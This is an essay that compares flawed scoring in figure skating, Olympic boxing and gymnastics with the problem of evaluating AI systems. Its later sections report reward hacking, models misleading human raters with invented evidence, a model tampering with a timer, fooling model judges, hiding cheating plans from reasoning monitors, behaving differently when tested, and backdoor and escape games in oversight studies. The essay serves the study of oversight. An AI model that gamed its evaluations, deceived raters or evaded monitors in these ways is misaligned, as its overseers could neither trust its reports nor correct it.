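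Until 2018, a jump in the second half of a skating program was worth 10% more than its base value, because jumping is harder on tired legs. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Alina Zagitova, a 15-year-old Russian, put all 11 of her free-skate jumps in the second half. They came in seven jumping passes, since one pass can combine two or three jumps. Hersh, in *Balancing act*, counted the passes that earned the bonus for each of the top ten women. Zagitova had seven, three skaters, including her teammate Evgenia Medvedeva, had five, and the other six had four.

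The ISU score sheet for the short program lists Zagitova's hardest combination, a triple Lutz followed by a triple loop, at 12.21 points. Without the bonus, it would have been worth 11.10. She landed the same combination in the free skate. Zagitova's final total was 239.57 to Medvedeva's 238.26, according to Olympedia, an Olympic statistics site. If Zagitova had skated that combination equally well in the first half of both programs, she would have scored 2.22 points less and lost the gold medal by 0.91.

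It's debatable whether this was an abuse. Zagitova did what the bonus rewarded, and it was hard. But it made her program lopsided, with no jumps in the first half. In principle, the judges could have lowered her program marks for that. She and Medvedeva tied in the free skate at 156.65, and according to the ISU sheet, Zagitova was 2.44 points behind on program marks and 2.44 ahead on elements. Judges may have preferred Medvedeva's skating for other reasons, so the gap in program marks doesn't show that they penalized the layout.

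Most skaters used the bonus more moderately. An even split of seven passes puts three or four in the second half, so the six women who put four there were hardly exploiting the bonus. But at that season's Russian championships, three of the top ten women put all seven in the second half, and another five put five there.

From the 2018–19 season, the bonus covered only the last jumping pass of the short program and the last three of the free skate. Skaters still have a reason to save their most valuable jumps for the end, but they gain nothing by leaving the first half without jumps. Tom Zakrajsek, an American coach, told Hersh that many choreographers had expected the limits to be two passes and four, so skaters had to rework programs that were already finished.

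In the same reform, the ISU cut the value of most quadruple jumps by about 8% to 14% and let skaters repeat only one type instead of two. Nathan Chen's six quads had supplied 72.41 of the 115.11 points of base value in his Olympic free skate. Vincent Zhou, who could do four types, supported the limit because a program with six or more quads had room for little else. But Ted Barton, who helped create the scoring system, argued that athletes are supposed to go "higher and harder". Both were looking at the same programs but disagreed about what skating was for, so more evidence about what skaters did could not have settled whether the rule needed fixing.

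### How boxing came to count button presses

Olympic boxing is a worse case, and it began with an attempt to stop cheating. According to Olympedia, Roy Jones Jr. of the United States landed 86 punches to 32 by Park Si-hun of South Korea in a 1988 Olympic final, but lost by three judges to two. The Los Angeles Times' *Will the Computer Change the Face of the Amateur Game?* (1991) reports that the president of the International Olympic Committee then ordered the boxing federation to eliminate biased scoring or face expulsion from the Games.

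The federation bought scoring machines that gave each of five judges a red button and a blue one. When a boxer landed a scoring punch, the judges pressed the matching button. The computer awarded a point only if at least three judges pressed the same button within about a second. This was meant to prevent a single corrupt judge from inventing or suppressing a punch.

Suppose each judge independently has a chance $p$ of seeing a particular punch and pressing in time. The chance that it scores is

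$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

| Chance that each judge presses in time | Chance that the punch scores |
|---|---|
| 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% |

A punch that judges notice 80% of the time is worth almost six times as many points on average as one they notice 30% of the time, even though they notice it less than three times as often. So the system heavily favored punches that were easy to see, such as a straight shot to the head from long range. A quick combination at close quarters was hard to see and even harder to record, because three punches might land before any judge pressed a button.

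This went badly at the 1992 Olympics, where Eric Griffin, the American world champion, lost 6–5 to Rafael Lozano of Spain. Sports Illustrated's *Wrong Count* (1992) reports that the judges had pressed Griffin's button 81 times and Lozano's 50, and that all five members of a backup jury with paper scorecards had Griffin winning. With five judges, five points can account for at most 25 presses, so at least 56 of the presses for Griffin added nothing to his score. One judge, back from a suspension for scoring no punches in two bouts, pressed for Griffin only eight times. Whenever he missed a punch, three of the other four judges had to press for it to score.

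Dividing the work among more judges didn't fix this. *An alternative computerised scoring system for amateur boxing*, a 2001 study of seven bouts, tested ten judges instead of five, with each watching only one boxer. The judges pressed their buttons significantly more often, but the system didn't record significantly more points. Under the normal system, an average of only 3.6 of the five judges picked the boxer who won according to frame-by-frame video. Seven bouts are too few to measure accuracy well, but the result suggests that overloaded judges were only part of the problem.

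### Did boxers change how they fought?

Before the first Olympic bout with scoring machines, coaches and officials expected boxing styles to change. In the 1991 article, Marco Sarfaraz, a referee who supported the machines, expected more upright boxing with straight punches because judges would struggle to record in-fighting. During the 1992 Games, the American Vernon Forrest watched three teammates win. Raul Marquez won 8–7, and Sergio Reyes won 10–2 despite being very active in all three rounds, but Chris Byrd won 21–3 with few obvious clean blows. "Fight like Chris," Forrest concluded in the Los Angeles Times' *Still a Few Bugs in System* (1992).

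Two decades later, officials described much the same change. Raja's *Introduction of New AIBA Scoring System*, written for the Indian federation, refers to an old style of single straight punches. Charles Butler, who chaired the medical commission of AIBA, the international federation, told the Associated Press (2013) that boxers aimed at the head because body shots earned nothing. A judge can easily see a head snap back. Both men may have been biased, though, because Butler was defending a rule change and Raja was promoting an earlier one.

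In bouts of the same length, knockouts fell from 6.4% of results before scoring machines were introduced to 2.1% afterwards, which fits a style built on touching the opponent visibly rather than hurting them. But the share of bouts that ended early for any reason didn't change, so referees may instead have stepped in sooner.

If punch counting had suppressed body punches, they should have increased when it ended in 2013. *Comparison of amateur boxing before and after the 2013 rules change* (2018) analyzed video of 29 Olympic bouts from before the change and 50 world championship bouts from after it. Boxers in the later bouts threw fewer punches, including fewer to the body, and moved their feet 20% more. This counts against Butler's account, but not decisively. Male boxers stopped wearing head guards at the same time, which gave them a new reason to stay out of range. The earlier bouts also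 seem to come from London 2012, when judges still counted punches but AIBA had already abolished the one-second window.

More recent bouts fit the story better. *Technical-tactical indicators associated with winning in elite amateur boxing* (Chen, Shapie and Chen, 2026) compared winners and losers in 108 bouts from 2019 to 2025. Winners landed 30.4% of their punches and losers 26.8%. Winners also made more successful counterattacks, whereas Butler had said that counterpunchers lost under the scoring machines. This is a correlation from one era, so it can't show that the rules made the difference. The machines probably pushed boxers toward visible single punches, but the evidence is mostly testimony from people who were there, plus the arithmetic of the scoring window.

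### Why AIBA stopped counting

AIBA changed how the machines scored bouts before abandoning them. New rules from AIBA (2011) dropped the one-second window and counted each judge's presses separately. A boxer's score for each round became the average of the three judges' totals that were closest together. This removed the absurdity Raja describes, in which all five judges individually had red ahead but the computer declared blue the winner.

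In January 2012, Stabroek News' *Boxing to scrap computerised scoring after London* (2012) reported that AIBA's president, Wu Ching-kuo, planned to replace the new system even though he had called it "impossible to manipulate". From 2013, judges gave the better boxer 10 points for each round and the other boxer fewer, as in professional boxing. By then, the punch-counting system was "widely loathed", according to Sports Illustrated (2016). The distorted style was only one reason for the change, because Wu also wanted the sport to look more like the professional version.

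The new scoring did not end the cheating that the machines were supposed to prevent. The Canadian law professor Richard McLaren led an investigation of the 2016 Olympics. *Independent Investigation of the AIBA Boxing Competitions* (McLaren Independent AIBA Investigation, 2021) concluded that officials had a system for manipulating bouts there. Judges signaled to each other by touching an ear or leaning forward. When supervisors learned one signal, the judges switched to another. "We were always a step behind," said Ray Silvas, a member of the commission that oversaw the judges.

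Many judges went along because they were being scored too. Witnesses said that a judge who was the lone dissenter in a 4–1 decision risked not being picked for future tournaments. So judges learned to agree with each other, which their own evaluators rewarded. A developer who ranks raters by how often they match the majority gives them the same incentive.

### How quickly can a sport close a gap?

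Officials in skating and boxing watched what competitors did and then rewrote the rules that had gone wrong. These revisions tend to follow the Olympic calendar. Liu and Shen note that skating's scoring changes of 2018–19 and 2022–23 each took effect in the season after a Winter Games. Boxing first used scoring machines at the 1989 world championships and kept the one-second window until 2011.

A sport can change its rules slowly because athletes also take time to adapt. A skater needs months to build a program and years to learn a quad, and then performs the result in public. Zagitova's layout was on television, and the score sheet had an "x" beside every jump that earned the bonus, so officials could see exactly what she had done and write a rule against it.

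AI training removes most of that protection. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, like the robot in the first section that held its hand in front of the camera instead of grasping the object. A model can learn to do this without understanding how the score differs from the intended goal, or even looking for a difference, because training favors whatever scored well.

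Suppose one output in 10,000 happens to contain a trick that the evaluator overrates, and each training update doubles the odds of producing it. After $k$ updates the odds are

$$\frac{2^k}{9{,}999},$$

so the trick appears in more than half of all outputs after 14 updates. Real training is less regular than this, but a run can easily include hundreds of updates. A committee that met after every one would still have to notice the trick among thousands of outputs, and a successful trick looks like an improvement in the score.

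### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) showed that this can happen with human evaluators, without anyone instructing the model to deceive them. Wen and colleagues used human feedback training on two kinds of task with known answers: programming problems and questions about long passages of text. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts on outputs from before and after the training.

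Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. On the reading questions, the trained model invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, and faulty ones more often passed the simple tests that people wrote to check them. The raters would presumably have caught more errors with unlimited time, but paid raters also work under time limits.

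The researchers also tried training with a perfect score, which rewarded a model only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, this was because the model hadn't been trained to explain itself, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and people tended to answer "unsure". Developers who used approval to choose between the two kinds of training could easily have picked the one that misled people.

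These models were small by current standards, and the exact numbers no longer matter much. The mechanism still matters because it requires only a rater who sometimes approves wrong answers and training that rewards approval.

### Do model judges resist better?

A model judge doesn't get tired, but it can make stranger mistakes than a person. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges comparing an answer with a reference solution would often pass a response that contained no answer at all. Sometimes a single colon was enough, or an opening line such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The researchers discovered this when a training run collapsed and the model began producing little except such openings, which its judge kept marking correct. A human rater would be unlikely to make this mistake, so someone writing a rubric would be unlikely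 to think of forbidding it.

Models trained with rubrics have learned subtler tricks, such as opening with a compliment on the user's question or closing by declaring how well the answer met the request (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, 2025). The 2026 experiments in *Rubric Dropout* and *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* showed the same problem, with the overall training score still rising after real quality had begun to fall.

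Models can also exploit automatic tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did so in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case it was supposed to make a program faster but tampered with the timer instead. When METR asked o3 ten times whether behavior like this matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time, so explaining the goal more clearly might not have helped.

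### What has helped?

Huang and colleagues fixed their rubric between training runs, much as the ISU fixed the bonus between Olympics. They looked for outputs with suspiciously high scores, sorted the tricks into types, and added criteria that penalized them in later training. They report that this made training more stable. Zhao and colleagues fixed the judge itself by training it on thousands of empty openings labeled as wrong, which nearly eliminated the errors they had found. Both fixes work only against tricks that someone has already noticed.

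Hiding the criteria can help against tricks that nobody has noticed yet. On a second set of METR's tasks, o3 cheated in less than 1% of attempts. METR thought this was probably because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the first set but not in the second. The two sets differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), tested the idea more directly by altering the tests for programming tasks to contradict the instructions. A model could then pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero.

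A sport could hardly hide its scoring criteria, because athletes need to know the rules to train. Developers can hide criteria from a model, but they also have to keep those criteria out of the training score. Once a hidden criterion adds to the reward, it is no longer useful as a check, because the model can learn to exploit it by trial and error. A skater who never saw the rulebook could work out the second-half bonus in the same way, given enough score sheets.

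Punishing models for planning to cheat can teach them to hide their plans. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had a second model read the written reasoning of a model in training. The reasoning often stated the plan to cheat openly, so the monitor caught far more cheating than one that saw only the actions. But when the researchers also penalized the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model eventually learned to cheat without mentioning the plan. Boxing's officials had the same trouble with signals, although the judges had to invent the new ones deliberately.

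### Performers who know they are being judged

An athlete always knows when the judges are watching, and this does little harm. The judges at the Olympics wanted to know how well Zagitova could skate that evening, and she had to show them. Knowing that they were watching couldn't by itself have enabled her to land seven jumping passes. The same is true of some AI tests. A model that recognizes a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems, although it could do badly on purpose.

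A model's awareness that it is being tested matters much more when a developer wants to know how it behaves outside tests. A model that is honest only during tests would pass every test of honesty. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at this.

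Recognizing a test changes how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. o3's rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they didn't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognizing the tests.

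Doping control is a closer comparison than a skating final. An athlete who knows the date of a drug test can arrange to be clean that day, so testers turn up unannounced during training. Developers can similarly check samples of a model's real work, where there is no artificial scenario to recognize. But they still have to judge whether the work was good, whereas a drug tester can look for a banned substance in the blood.

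## Do machines make judges better?

Sports judges too have tools, such as cameras that let them watch a performance in slow motion or from another side, and newer systems that measure the angle of a gymnast's hips. How much these tools help depends on what the judges were missing and whether they can tell when a tool is wrong.

### What does a replay add?

Gymnastics judges have to notice many details in a few seconds, and they do it all day. Allen, Fenton and Parry interviewed nine people in the sport for *Computerised Gymnastics Judging Scoring System Implementation*. One judge described concentrating from six in the morning until ten at night, two days in a row. Five of the nine said that skills had become so fast or complex that it was hard to see exactly what a gymnast had done. One interviewee recalled the 2019 European Championships, where a title depended on whether a gymnast had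 stepped off the floor area, and it was unclear whether she or he had.

A replay gives judges more time, but sometimes they need a different camera angle. At the 2022 Winter Olympics, Max Parrot of Canada won the snowboard slopestyle, in which riders do tricks on rails and jumps, with a run that scored 90.96. On one jump he grabbed his knee instead of his board, which should have lowered his score. The grab looked fine from the judges' camera angle, so extra judges with the same view wouldn't have helped, but another angle on television made the mistake obvious. Su Yiming of China came second with 88.70, so a deduction of more than 2.26 points would have changed the winner.

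Replays are less useful for deciding how serious a fault is. In 2018, Spitz and colleagues showed elite football referees fouls, some at normal speed and some in slow motion. The referees were about equally accurate on the basic decision (61% at normal speed and 63% in slow motion), but they gave harsher punishments after slow motion. A gymnastics judge who watches a wobble in slow motion might also deduct too much.

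Gymnastics limits video replay to keep competitions on schedule. Under the FIG appendix, officials can normally use video only after an appeal or when the scoring system blocks a score. In an apparatus final, the system blocks a difficulty score that is at least 0.1 above the supervisor's or at least 0.5 below it. The stricter limit on high scores makes sense if gymnasts reliably appeal scores that are too low, since nobody appeals a score that is too high.

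Appeals are an unreliable way to correct judging errors, though. At the 2024 Olympics, judges failed to credit an element in American gymnast Jordan Chiles's floor routine. Her coach appealed, and the extra 0.1 moved Chiles from fifth to third. Romania then argued that the appeal had come four seconds late, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport took the medal away. In January 2026, a Swiss court sent the case back because of new video evidence about the timing. According to an essay from CAFE, none of this would have happened if AI had scored the routine.

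Nobody appeals an overrated AI answer either, and training reinforces whatever the evaluators overrate. A developer who can recheck only some of the scores should therefore probably start with the highest ones.

### How does gymnastics' Judging Support System work?

The FIG, now also called World Gymnastics, has been developing its Judging Support System with the Japanese company Fujitsu since 2017. A Russian news report, Life.ru's *Международная федерация гимнастики хочет заменить судей на ИИ* (2026), describes the current version, drawing on an interview that the federation's president, Morinari Watanabe, gave to The Athletic. The process has roughly four steps:

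1. Four to eight cameras around the apparatus film the gymnast.
2. Software finds the joints and limbs in the footage and builds a three-dimensional model of the performance.
3. The software measures the angles between parts of the body and compares the movement with the federation's definitions to identify each element.
4. The difficulty judges can look at the results before they enter their score.

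Body angles affect difficulty as well as execution. A somersault with a straight body (a layout) is usually worth more than the same somersault with the hips bent (a pike). If a gymnast bends too far during a layout, the judges may credit the easier element, which lowers her difficulty score.

People make the final decision. The FIG appendix, updated in May 2026, calls this kind of tool a "scoring assistance system" and says it is not designed to replace the existing judging. The system supports the difficulty score and leaves execution to the panel. If a review with the system finds a possible error in the difficulty score, the head of the competition's senior jury raises it with the judges, who can change their score. If they refuse, the head of the jury can overrule them.

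Letting both judges and supervisors consult the system before they enter a score looks like a mistake. As in rhythmic gymnastics, supervisors enter their score before they see the judges' score, which should keep the two independent. But if the system misidentifies an element and everyone trusts it, the two scores will match and nothing will be blocked. The federation could avoid this by showing supervisors the system's results only after they have entered a score, as it already does with replays.

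The risk depends on how often the system is wrong. CAFE's essay puts its accuracy at roughly 90% across nearly 2,000 elements, without a source. Suppose that this is right, that it applies to each element separately and that errors are independent. A women's routine has eight counted elements, so the chance that the system identifies all of them correctly is

$$0.9^8 = 0.43.$$

The system would then make at least one error in more than half of all routines. Most of these errors would probably be easy for a judge to notice, and the system may have improved since. Still, at 90% accuracy it could easily have missed the element that Chiles's judges missed.

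### What happened in Rotterdam?

The federation first tried the system at the 2019 World Championships. In October 2026, judges at the World Championships in Rotterdam could use it on all ten men's and women's apparatus for the first time, according to Life.ru, but people still gave the final scores.

Watanabe wants to go much further. McCharles (2026), in *Watanabe*, a post on a gymnastics coaching blog, quotes him as saying, "Our dream is to have no judges, only computers and AI awarding scores." But in the interview that Life.ru reports, he expected judges to keep a role in disputed cases. He argued that modern skills are too complex for the eye to catch every small deviation. He hopes to use the system at the 2028 Olympics. He failed to get it into the Tokyo and Paris Games because a contract gives the Swiss company Omega exclusive rights to Olympic timing and scoring until 2032.

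McCharles supports the experiment but writes in *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* (2026) that the software can't analyze curved lines of the body. This is probably because a model built from joints treats the body as straight segments. It can record where the shoulders and hips are, but it captures little of how the back bends between them.

McCharles also alleges that judges in Rotterdam downgraded layout and pike positions that other judges had accepted only weeks earlier, which he calls unethical and unfair. If the software measures a gently curved body as bent at the hips, the two complaints could have the same cause. But McCharles writes that he only assumed the software was responsible, and judges may have been stricter because it was a world championship. The federation could test whether the software affected the scores by giving the same videos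 to two groups of judges, one with the system and one without.

Even if the software did cause the downgrades, its measurements may have been correct. Judges may have been accepting positions the written rules didn't allow. The gymnasts would still have a fair complaint, because they had built their routines around how judges applied the rules. A new measuring tool can change the standard without anyone changing the rulebook, so the federation should probably announce the stricter standard well before the competition.

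An earlier post on the same blog, *Nate Salsman & Kensley Behel on Men's Rotterdam Worlds qualifications* (2026), describes the system as prone to mistakes and "hallucinations" but gives no example. Hardy Fink, a veteran judge who attended the championships, left worried about how officials had used the system. *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026) reports that his long list of concerns and suggested improvements has gone to the federation's decision makers.

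### Why did skating measure jumps and not tell the judges?

Before the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan, the International Olympic Committee was considering AI to help skating judges count the rotations in a jump, according to AIhub's *AI is coming to Olympic judging* (2026). The Committee was also considering measuring height and take-off angle automatically in snowboarding and skiing.

CAFE reports that fourteen high-resolution cameras filmed the jumps in the team skating event, and viewers at home could learn a skater's time in the air and landing speed. The nine judges watched with their own eyes. The ISU had been testing cameras that analyze technical elements but hadn't yet given judges the results. Similarly, MIT's *3 Questions* describes how Jerry Lu, who built the jump-tracking tool OOFSkate, planned to work with NBC on explaining the scoring to commentators and viewers.

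This can leave the audience better informed than the officials, as in Parrot's case. But a measurement that is usually within a few degrees would be fine for television and could still put a jump on the wrong side of a scoring threshold. A quadruple Lutz, for example, loses 2.30 points of base value if the technical panel finds it more than a quarter of a turn short. The ISU would need to know how large the errors are before deciding whether the cameras are more reliable than the panel.

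### Models that point out flaws to raters

AI developers can give their raters a critique of each answer as a similar aid, with a second model listing possible flaws. In a 2022 OpenAI experiment, people given model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone.

OpenAI extended this to computer code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had just found it. This gave the researchers known errors to train the critic on. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did.

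But the critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Teams of a person and the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the people helped mainly by rejecting false alarms. These models are old, and current ones find far more, as the medical results in *FindTheFlaws* suggest.

A critic can also make a rater less careful. Suppose that a rater working alone finds 40% of flaws, that a critic finds 70%, and that their misses are independent. If the rater keeps looking for flaws as before, together they will find

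$$1 - 0.6 \times 0.3 = 82\%.$$

If the rater stops looking whenever the critic finds nothing, the pair will find only 70% of the flaws. The same happens if the rater keeps looking but can find only flaws that the critic also finds. So a developer needs to measure how well the pair performs, because the critic's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the rater adds anything.

### Which cases should people decide?

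Watanabe's plan to leave only disputed cases to judges has a counterpart in AI. A model rates everything, and people rate the cases where the model isn't confident. Sophie Bridgers, Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on fact-checking AI output. Dividing the cases by the model's confidence worked better than relying on the model or people alone.

Suppose the model is confident in 80% of cases and gets 95% of those right, but gets only 60% of the rest right. People get 75% right in both groups.

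| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything | 75% |
| The model decides everything | 88% |
| People decide the cases where the model is unsure | 91% |
| The same, but people are right in only 50% of those cases | 86% |

Dividing the work this way helps only if people are better than the model at the cases that are hard for the model. As models improve, the remaining cases are likely to be hard for people too. In the last row, asking people makes the result worse. Nobody checks the cases where the model is confident, so all its mistakes there go uncorrected.

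Bridgers and colleagues also gave people an AI assistant for the same task, which improved their accuracy further. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at judging when to trust it if it showed only search results and the evidence it had found.

This suggests changing the gymnastics system to show judges measurements, such as a hip angle of 150 degrees, instead of the name and value of the element. A judge who sees only the angle still has to decide what it means under the rules, and can compare it with what she saw. If she sees the name and value, it is easier just to copy them. The evidence is from fact-checking, so gymnastics would need its own test, which the federation could run cheaply on old videos.

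### Does debate help the judge?

Debate is meant to help a weaker judge find errors by having two models argue opposite sides and point out each other's mistakes.

Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about long stories. Only the debaters could read the story, which stood in for the gap between an expert and a layperson. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could support their claims with quotations, and a tool marked the ones that really appeared in the story, so the judges could rely on some of the evidence without having read the text.

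The judge in this experiment had less information than the debaters, but could have answered the questions after reading the story. But reading a whole proof won't help an evaluator who can't follow it. In another 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer without a debate.

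### What happens as the gap grows?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how a supervisor's chances of success change as the system it supervises gets stronger. Many models played both roles in four games between a supervisor and an opponent that tries to defeat supervision. All the supervisors were models, so the study did not directly measure human supervisors.

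They gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, on the scale that chess uses. If the supervisor's rating in a game is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the supervisor's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A supervisor whose rating equals the opponent's has a 50% chance of success, and one who is 400 points behind has a 9% chance. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers from different models. They fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability. The table gives the success rates these lines predict when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

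| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly working against the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice malicious behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is close to chance, since a judge who flips a coin wins half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher rate shouldn't reassure anyone. More encouragingly, stronger models made better judges but were no more successful as debaters, at least on the main set of questions. If that continued, improving the judge would help even against very persuasive debaters.

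Code showed the opposite pattern, with opponents gaining more from general ability than supervisors did. Opponents gained because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, though their working backdoors fooled the supervisor no more often than those from weaker models. The backdoors were also fairly simple, and a person could often have spotted them.

The predicted rates already include a possible remedy, which is to supervise in stages. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose that skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and that the final model is 400 points ahead of the first supervisor. The benefit of an intermediate stage depends on whether supervising is easier than evading supervision:

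- If the supervisor would have a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent, supervising the final model directly succeeds 50% of the time. With two stages of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time.
- If the supervisor would have no advantage, direct supervision succeeds 9% of the time. With two stages, each succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed only 6% of the time.

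So staged supervision relies on the same principle as Leike's case for optimism, that evaluating is easier than producing. Where the principle fails, adding stages makes supervision worse. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, but Engels and colleagues warn that errors at one stage could affect the next.

The exact percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the models are now well out of date and the researchers told them to be deceptive. Models that learned to deceive in training may behave differently. But the gap matters more than the absolute level of either side. AI systems are improving much faster than raters, so without better help, raters will probably fall further behind.

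### Can people judge quality if they can't check the measurements?

In the post that quotes Watanabe, McCharles proposes a compromise in which computers measure height, distance and angles, and people judge artistry. CAFE reaches much the same conclusion in its essay. Most of the people Allen and colleagues interviewed doubted that a computer could judge artistry at all.

The essay supports the human half of this division with the example of people who sort day-old chicks by sex. Experts could sort 800 an hour with 98% accuracy but couldn't explain how. Trainees learned by guessing while a master told them whether they were right. The example shows that people can have skills they can't put into words. But anyone can check the experts by waiting a few weeks for the chicks to grow up, and there is no similar check on a judge's feeling that one routine was more alive than another.

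Machine measurement works in gymnastics because people can check it. A judge who doubts a hip angle can pause the video and look, and engineers can test the cameras against a dummy with its hips bent to a known angle. People can check some AI evaluations too, by running a program's tests or looking up a quotation. In these cases, a model can do the tedious work while people decide whether the output is any good.

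Having machines measure and people judge quality doesn't work when the measurement is itself a judgment that no person can verify. Suppose a model reviews two million lines of code and reports that they contain no backdoor, and a person then decides whether the program is useful enough to release. A backdoor would make even a well-designed program unfit for release, so it can't be treated as a small deduction from the program's score. The person's decision therefore depends almost entirely on a report they can't check.

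A model that reports a flaw can often prove it, as in Leike's example of the code base, but a model that finds no flaw usually can't prove that none exists. A formal proof is an exception, but few programs have one.

Debate is an attempt to get around this. If a capable opponent has every reason to find a flaw and can't, that is some evidence that the answer is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on the opponent's ability, which the judge may be unable to assess, and on whether the opponent really tries. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

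People do seem to have a lasting role in deciding what they want. Bridgers and colleagues argue that an action can't be in line with human values if nobody would endorse it, even after careful thought, so people will have to be consulted in some form. Even if developers used a model to predict what a panel of thoughtful people would decide, they would still have to compare some of its predictions with the decisions of real panels. A panel also has to judge a plan by what it believes the plan will do. If that belief comes from a model's forecast that nobody can check, the panel may endorse a plan it would have rejected had it known the consequences.
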